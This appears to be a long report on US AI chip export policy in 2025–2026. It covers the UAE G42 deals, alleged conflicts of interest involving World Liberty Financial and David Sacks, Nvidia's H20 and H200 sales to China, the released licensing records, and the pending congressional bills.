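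G42 might also rent its chips to Chinese companies over the internet. According to Freifeld, this was one reason officials had argued over licences for companies like G42. The July rule left existing restrictions on dangerous uses and users in force, but BIS did not issue its remote-access rule until November. For the four months in between, G42 could import chips freely, and the UAE's own promise was the main public safeguard against large-scale commercial rental to China.

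Combs (2026) reported in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* that Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, called some commentary on the July rule inaccurate and argued that the change would strengthen AI security. Al Kaissi has an obvious interest in the outcome. His claim is plausible to the extent that the UAE must protect American technology to keep its new status, but that requirement is only enforceable if the United States is willing to withdraw the status from a wartime partner.

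Some critics worry about the Emirati state itself. G42 belongs to the man who runs the country's national security, and in 2019 he was caught up in a scandal over operatives who had spied on human rights activists for the UAE. A government that controls a large computing cluster can use it for surveillance or military work without involving China. It also gains leverage over American companies that have spent billions of dollars on its territory.

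The administration responds that the UAE is a trusted partner and that American companies would own or operate much of the capacity. BIS has also set the licence-free status of G42 and Core42 to expire on 6 April 2027. If they have not become US companies by then, they must apply to keep it. Becoming US companies would give US regulators more control over them, though their data centres would still be in Abu Dhabi.

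### World Liberty Financial

While the governments negotiated over chips, Sheikh Tahnoon's companies were doing business with the families of Trump and Witkoff. The two families helped found World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company, in 2024. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, two of the sheikh's lieutenants signed a contract to buy 49 per cent of it for $500 million. Both men held senior positions at G42. The Wall Street Journal revealed the purchase a year later, and a World Liberty spokesperson confirmed it to Weiss for *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto* (2026).

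A second transaction became public on 1 May 2025, two weeks before the announcement in Abu Dhabi. MGX was investing $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, and would pay in USD1, World Liberty's stablecoin. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to keep at a fixed value, in this case one dollar. The issuer takes in a dollar for every token, invests the dollars and keeps the interest. In effect, MGX left World Liberty a $2 billion deposit, which the Times estimated could earn tens of millions of dollars a year. The purchase of the 49 per cent stake, by contrast, paid directly for part of the business.

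The Times found overlaps between the stablecoin and chip deals, but no evidence that either side had explicitly offered the stablecoin deal in return for the chips. A G42 executive, Fiacc Larkin, was also World Liberty's chief strategic adviser, and Witkoff pressed for the chip deal while his family's company was securing the Emirati investment. The White House said Witkoff was "briefed" on the chip talks but "did not participate", and that he was selling his interest in World Liberty. It called the stablecoin transaction "totally unrelated to any government business". MGX said it had chosen USD1 for commercial reasons.

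The Times published these findings more than four months before the 49 per cent purchase became public, so they do not settle whether that purchase influenced the chip decision. A World Liberty spokesperson told Weiss that any such claim was "100% false", and the White House said Trump had no conflict because his children manage his assets in a trust. He still benefits from the trust. A conflict of interest exists when an official's family gains from a foreign government's goodwill while the official decides what that government may buy, whether or not there is an explicit bargain, which would be hard to prove.

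### Sacks's investments and waivers

Neither the Times nor Weiss reported that Sacks owned part of World Liberty. His closest known connection to it was through Craft Ventures, which had invested in BitGo, the company that was to hold the reserves behind USD1. In an ethics waiver, the White House judged that stake too small to affect his work.

The more direct questions concerned Sacks's financial ties to the Gulf and to AI. Early investors in his venture capital firm, Craft, included the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, which Sheikh Tahnoon now oversees, and Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund. A Craft spokeswoman said the Emirati money was a "tiny percentage" of its funds. Until at least March 2025, Sacks also had money in a fund that held shares in TSMC, Amazon and Meta.

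On 31 March 2025 the White House counsel, David Warrington, signed a waiver covering Sacks's AI investments. Warrington wrote that these made up less than 2 per cent of Sacks's personal holdings and that AI investments made up less than 1 per cent of the holdings of his firm, Craft. He added that Sacks and Craft were selling almost all of their remaining AI investments and would finish by the end of June. Craft later said that Sacks had completed the sales he promised, and the White House said that he had "no financial interest in the U.A.E. chip deal".

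A small percentage of a billionaire official's wealth can still be a large sum, since 2 per cent of $1 billion is $20 million. Percentages are also a poor measure of a venture capitalist's relationships. Craft may want to raise money again from Gulf funds whose governments were asking Sacks for chips, and selling his AI shares would not remove that interest.

By December 2025, Sacks and Craft still had more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called his waivers a "sham" and compared them to a pardon in advance. Sacks replied on *All-In* that he had given up investments worth hundreds of millions of dollars and that the job had cost him money. He also said the Office of Government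 Ethics had approved his waivers. His sacrifice may well have been real, but it doesn't settle whether the investments he kept created a conflict of interest.

### The war and the building sites

The Iran war exposed the risk of attacks on Gulf data centres, which had played little part in the dispute over smuggling and rental. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and another in Bahrain. A month later Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target, with a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

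Reuters, citing six unnamed sources, reported that by September the Emiratis were revising the plan for the 5-gigawatt campus. They would probably spread the later data centres across the country instead of putting everything on one site of ten square miles, and they were considering air defences and underground buildings. Stargate UAE was to go ahead with some added protection, and G42 said that work was progressing as planned. Spreading out the data centres would make the computing power harder to destroy but would give inspectors more places to visit.

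Neither country had come close to its headline numbers by late 2026. On 26 October the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, 4 per cent of the planned campus, were still only "expected" to start operating that year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. That month Humain announced a programme with Nvidia for about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts, beginning in the last quarter of 2026, with large deployments from the middle of 2027. If those figures describe the same equipment, each chip needs about 3 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other machinery. At that rate, Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts could run about 64,000 chips, nearly twice the number Commerce licensed to G42 in November 2025. All these figures describe permission or capacity rather than chips delivered.

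Democrats in Washington have focused on the World Liberty stake. On 23 June 2026 Elizabeth Warren and four other senior Democratic senators asked the Republican chairs of their committees to hold hearings on the stake and whether it had influenced policy. After the July rule, Warren also called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). In late November, IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026) described renewed scrutiny of the stake and the chip approvals that followed it.

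The turmoil at Nvidia gave Congress another reason to look at chip exports. Huang appeared on Capitol Hill on 1 December, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang faces US lawmakers over China links and chip exports* (2026), and by then members of both parties wanted chip controls in the annual defence bill. Before Huang's return, Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, told Hancock that the deals with G42 and Humain rested on agreements between governments and would survive Huang's departure. Hancock wrote that the Gulf governments were more immediately concerned that Washington might become slower to approve further exports. Such a delay would affect Saudi Arabia more, because Humain still needs licences for its chips, while G42 does not need them until at least April 2027.

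## Nvidia's sales to China

Sacks defended the Gulf deals as sales to friendly countries. For China, he argued instead that selling chips to Chinese companies would hurt Huawei more than it would help the buyers. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the weakened H20, but in January 2026 it opened the way to licences for the H200, which has nearly seven times the total processing performance.

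### The H20, stopped and released

Nvidia disclosed on 15 April 2025 that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and that it expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and commitments. The H20 was below the main threshold for total processing performance (TPP), but the government acted because of the speed of the chip's memory and its links to other chips. It told Nvidia it was worried about Chinese supercomputers. The Commerce Department made the decision, and Sacks is better known for defending its reversal three months later.

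On 14 July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. Huang had just met Trump, and the New York Times reported that Huang had found an ally in Sacks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the reversal to trade talks over Chinese rare-earth magnets, which suggests that Huawei was not the only consideration.

Sacks gave the strategic case for the sales the next day. He told CNBC that the United States should not sell China its best and latest chips, but that the H20 was a "deprecated chip" (Lowe, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*, 2025). Programmers use "deprecated" for something that still works but is being phased out by its maker. Sacks also said that the sales would weaken Huawei's attempt to win more of the world market (Bloomberg, *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs*, 2025).

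Sacks argues that when a Chinese developer buys H20s, Huawei loses revenue it could have invested, and the developer's engineers keep writing software for Nvidia's CUDA instead of improving Huawei's tools. In his view, China meanwhile gets a chip too weak to close the gap in AI training. The argument fails if Huawei would have sold its chips anyway, or if the H20 is more useful than his description of it as "deprecated" implies.

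In August the administration added a condition that Nvidia and its American competitor AMD give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from the licensed chips. Trump said he had asked Huang for 20 per cent and that Huang had talked him down. The payment fits poorly with Sacks's reasoning. If the sales were a way to beat Huawei, the levy made Nvidia a weaker competitor. It also would not make the sales safer if they were dangerous.

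Nvidia ended up with little revenue to share. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia at the end of July over alleged security flaws in the H20, then discouraged companies from buying the chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to October 2025.

### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent going to the United States. The announcement followed a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Sacks backed the approach, but Trump made the decision.

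The H200 is a much bigger step up in arithmetic than in memory:

| | H20 | H200 | H200 ÷ H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 148 trillion | 989 trillion | 6.7 |
| TPP (operations in trillions × 16) | 2,368 | 15,824 | 6.7 |
| Memory | 96 GB | 141 GB | 1.5 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4,000 GB/s | 4,800 GB/s | 1.2 |

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. A chip has to read all of it to produce each token (a word or part of a word) for one user. The H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes a second, so it can do this at most 57 times a second. The H200 can read 4,800, which raises the limit to about 69. The H20 is therefore only modestly slower for this kind of work. The H200 has a larger advantage when a chip serves many users at once, and its advantage is largest in training.

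Nvidia's B200 has about fifteen times the total processing performance of the H20 but only 2.3 times that of the H200, which makes it harder to defend calling the H200 "deprecated". The administration argued that the chips on sale were generations behind the latest technology, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). Selling the H200 technically followed Sacks's rule against selling the best chips, but a buyer could make up most of the difference between an H200 and a B200 by buying two or three times as many H200s.

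BIS put the decision into effect in January 2026 by moving to case-by-case review. The limit of 21,000 TPP is just above the MI325X's total of about 20,900, so BIS may well have chosen the number to let that AMD chip through. Applicants had to show that the exports would not reduce supply for American customers and that the Chinese buyers had compliance and screening procedures. The chips also had to pass independent testing in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

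The testing requirement also helped the government collect its 25 per cent. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the government charges a tariff when the chips enter the United States for testing on their way to China. The Constitution allows tariffs on imports but forbids taxes on exports, which had made the August arrangement legally doubtful.

### "They're rejecting our chips"

Four days after Trump's announcement, Sacks said in an interview that China had worked out the American strategy and was turning down the H200 in favour of its own chips. "They're rejecting our chips," he said, citing news reports (Bloomberg, *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says*, 2025). He signalled that he was unsure whether the strategy would work.

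This was a candid remark about a policy he had supported, and it exposed a gap in his reasoning. Sacks assumes that customers decide which chips to buy, and that they will choose the better chip and stay with its maker. In China the government can overrule them, and Beijing had a strong reason to do so if it believed, as Sacks did, that American chips would hold Huawei back. The strategy could work only if Beijing failed to notice it or needed the chips too much to refuse them.

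Chinese companies, however, were still interested. On 19 December, a week after Sacks's remark, Nvidia applied to export 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). The application does not show that Tencent had ordered the chips, and Nvidia had good reason to request a large allowance, but it is unlikely to have requested so many for a customer that did not want them.

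### Whether Nvidia's chips replace Huawei's

Critics of the sales argue that they add to China's computing power without reducing Huawei's sales. Chinese developers want more computing power than they can get, and Huawei already sells every AI chip it can make. Factory capacity and the supply of fast memory limit Huawei's output, so gaining or losing a few customers would not change it. If Tencent buys an H200, the Huawei chip it might have bought goes to another company in the queue.

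Nvidia's sales would leave China's total computing power unchanged only if Huawei sold an equal amount less. Huawei's Ascend 910C performs roughly 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 12,500. So 100,000 H200s would have to displace about 127,000 Ascend 910Cs. In June 2025 Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year, and that most or all would go to companies in China. On his estimate, 127,000 chips would have been more than 60 per cent of Huawei's output for the year.

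Twenty former officials and policy specialists, including Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, wrote to Lutnick in July 2025 to oppose the H20 sales. They stressed how well the chip runs finished models. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, also wrote to Lutnick in protest. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the H200 decision "crazy" in January 2026 and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so Amodei has a commercial interest in limiting their access to chips, as Huang does in selling to them.

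In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), Chris McGuire, a former State Department official at the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated that the total computing power of Huawei's AI chips would be 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. If he is right, Huawei is growing more slowly than Nvidia and must meet demand at home before it can capture any foreign market. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, Scissors and Wong (2026) later accused Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes for China.

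Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that White House officials expected Huawei to be able to make a few million Ascend 910Cs in 2026, at least ten times Kessler's estimate for 2025. With that many chips, Huawei might soon run short of customers, and Nvidia's sales in China would then cut into Huawei's. Sacks's case is also more long-term than his critics'. In his view, even if Huawei sells out this year, Chinese engineers who work on its chips will fix its software, which will make Huawei harder to beat abroad in 2028. The critics can answer that Beijing will give Huawei customers and money whatever Nvidia does.

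The evidence from 2026 mostly supports the critics on supply. In November the research group Epoch AI published *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. It estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. A comparison of two sites can't give the national totals, since China may spread its chips more widely. Still, if Huawei had millions of chips to spare, it would presumably have put more of them in this data centre.

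Sacks has a better case on quality. The Chinese developer DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek also published the code it uses to run the model on them, the sort of shared software that Sacks feared would develop around Huawei. But companies can move the work of answering customers' questions to a new chip more easily than they can move training. If Chinese companies can serve their users on Huawei chips, they can keep imported H200s for training, and the two kinds of chip would complement each other.

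Beijing's conduct also gives Sacks some support. Chinese companies were short of computing power, so officials had little commercial reason to keep H200s out unless they thought the chips would hurt Huawei. They may have had other motives, such as fear of hidden flaws or of another American cut-off. A real test would be whether Huawei cut its prices or built up unsold stock when H200s arrived in large numbers, but no large shipments arrived in 2026.

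### What BIS approved

On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records that the government normally keeps confidential. Companies had asked to sell 3,444,160 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS had approved 879,868, or about a quarter. The approvals came from 21 applications and covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X.

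Nvidia received approval to sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, 43,000 to Baidu and 4,000 to the carmaker BYD. AMD could sell 75,000 each to the ride-hailing company DiDi, the video company Kuaishou, and subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. These buyers account for 572,000 chips, and roughly 308,000 more were for other buyers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee also said in a press release, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), that Nvidia had proposed to sell through possible smuggling fronts.

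Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. The list restricts the Pentagon's own dealings with a company but does not by itself forbid exports to it. The Pentagon added some buyers only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Even so, the approvals are awkward for a policy that promised strict security conditions, because a chip that Alibaba buys for its cloud business can serve military customers as easily as commercial ones.

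Sacks left in late March 2026, in the middle of the period the records cover. The committee's totals combine the months before and after, so they do not show how many chips BIS approved before he left. Some approvals clearly came later, since Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters in July that a unit of the telecoms company ZTE and two other Chinese firms were among the latest to get permission.

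### What reached China

The BIS tables, dated 11 May, list the licensed chips as "Approved, not shipped". Reuters also reported in May that Nvidia had not delivered any H200s under the new policy, so all deliveries under it came after Sacks had left. On 14 July Kessler told Mast's committee that shipments had begun but were "very few". Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, noted that Kessler's answer covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland.

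By then Beijing was the main obstacle. In August it let ByteDance and Tencent take their first deliveries under case-by-case import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. That meant Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. At 700 watts each, 600,000 H200s would draw 420 megawatts, excluding cooling.

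Reuters reported in early November that about that many H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's permission. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter to 25 October. At about $27,000 a chip, a price Reuters had reported at the end of 2025, that would be about 90,000 H200s.

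These figures are hard to reconcile. At least 300,000 of the chips BIS had approved by May were AMD's, which leaves at most 580,000 for Nvidia. To have 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, Nvidia would have had to ship all of those and some approved later, but its revenue suggests a much smaller number. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the stored chips as sales, or the estimate of the stockpile may be too high. The number in use on the mainland was probably in the tens of thousands, a small fraction of what BIS had approved.

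Kress also said that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. Licensed sales had not given China the large addition to its computing power that critics feared, and Nvidia had not taken the market from Huawei as Sacks hoped.

### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress had tried to limit such sales since 2025. That year Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to remove the GAIN AI Act from the annual defence bill. Mast's AI Overwatch Act went further. It would have required the administration to notify Congress before AI chips were exported to China, and let Congress block the sale. In January 2026 Sacks replied "Correct" to a post on X that called the bill an attempt by Trump's opponents to undermine the president's authority. The House Foreign Affairs Committee still approved the bill that month,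 with strong support from both parties.

In July Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got his version of the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Two related measures were moving with it, and Beijing condemned all three as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). In November lawmakers and advocates told The Straits Times that the allegations about Huang had made Congress more likely to pass the measures (*Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access*, 2026).

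On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last of the leaders to agree that the three measures could join the final defence bill. Faisal (2026) describes their terms in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to such chips abroad. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported chips. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and would give allied governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

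The bill's ban on Blackwell chips is close to the position Sacks took in July 2025, when he said the United States should not sell China its best chips. The bill differs by giving Congress a say over sales of all less advanced chips. Nvidia could still sell the H200 with a licence, but Congress would have a month to block each sale.

Scott gave his approval shortly before his committee questioned Huang about smuggling and Nvidia's compliance with the rules. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted to know why Nvidia had profited at the expense of national security and "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he declines to appear on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). By 4 December congressional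 leaders had not released the final defence bill, which both chambers must pass and Trump must sign.
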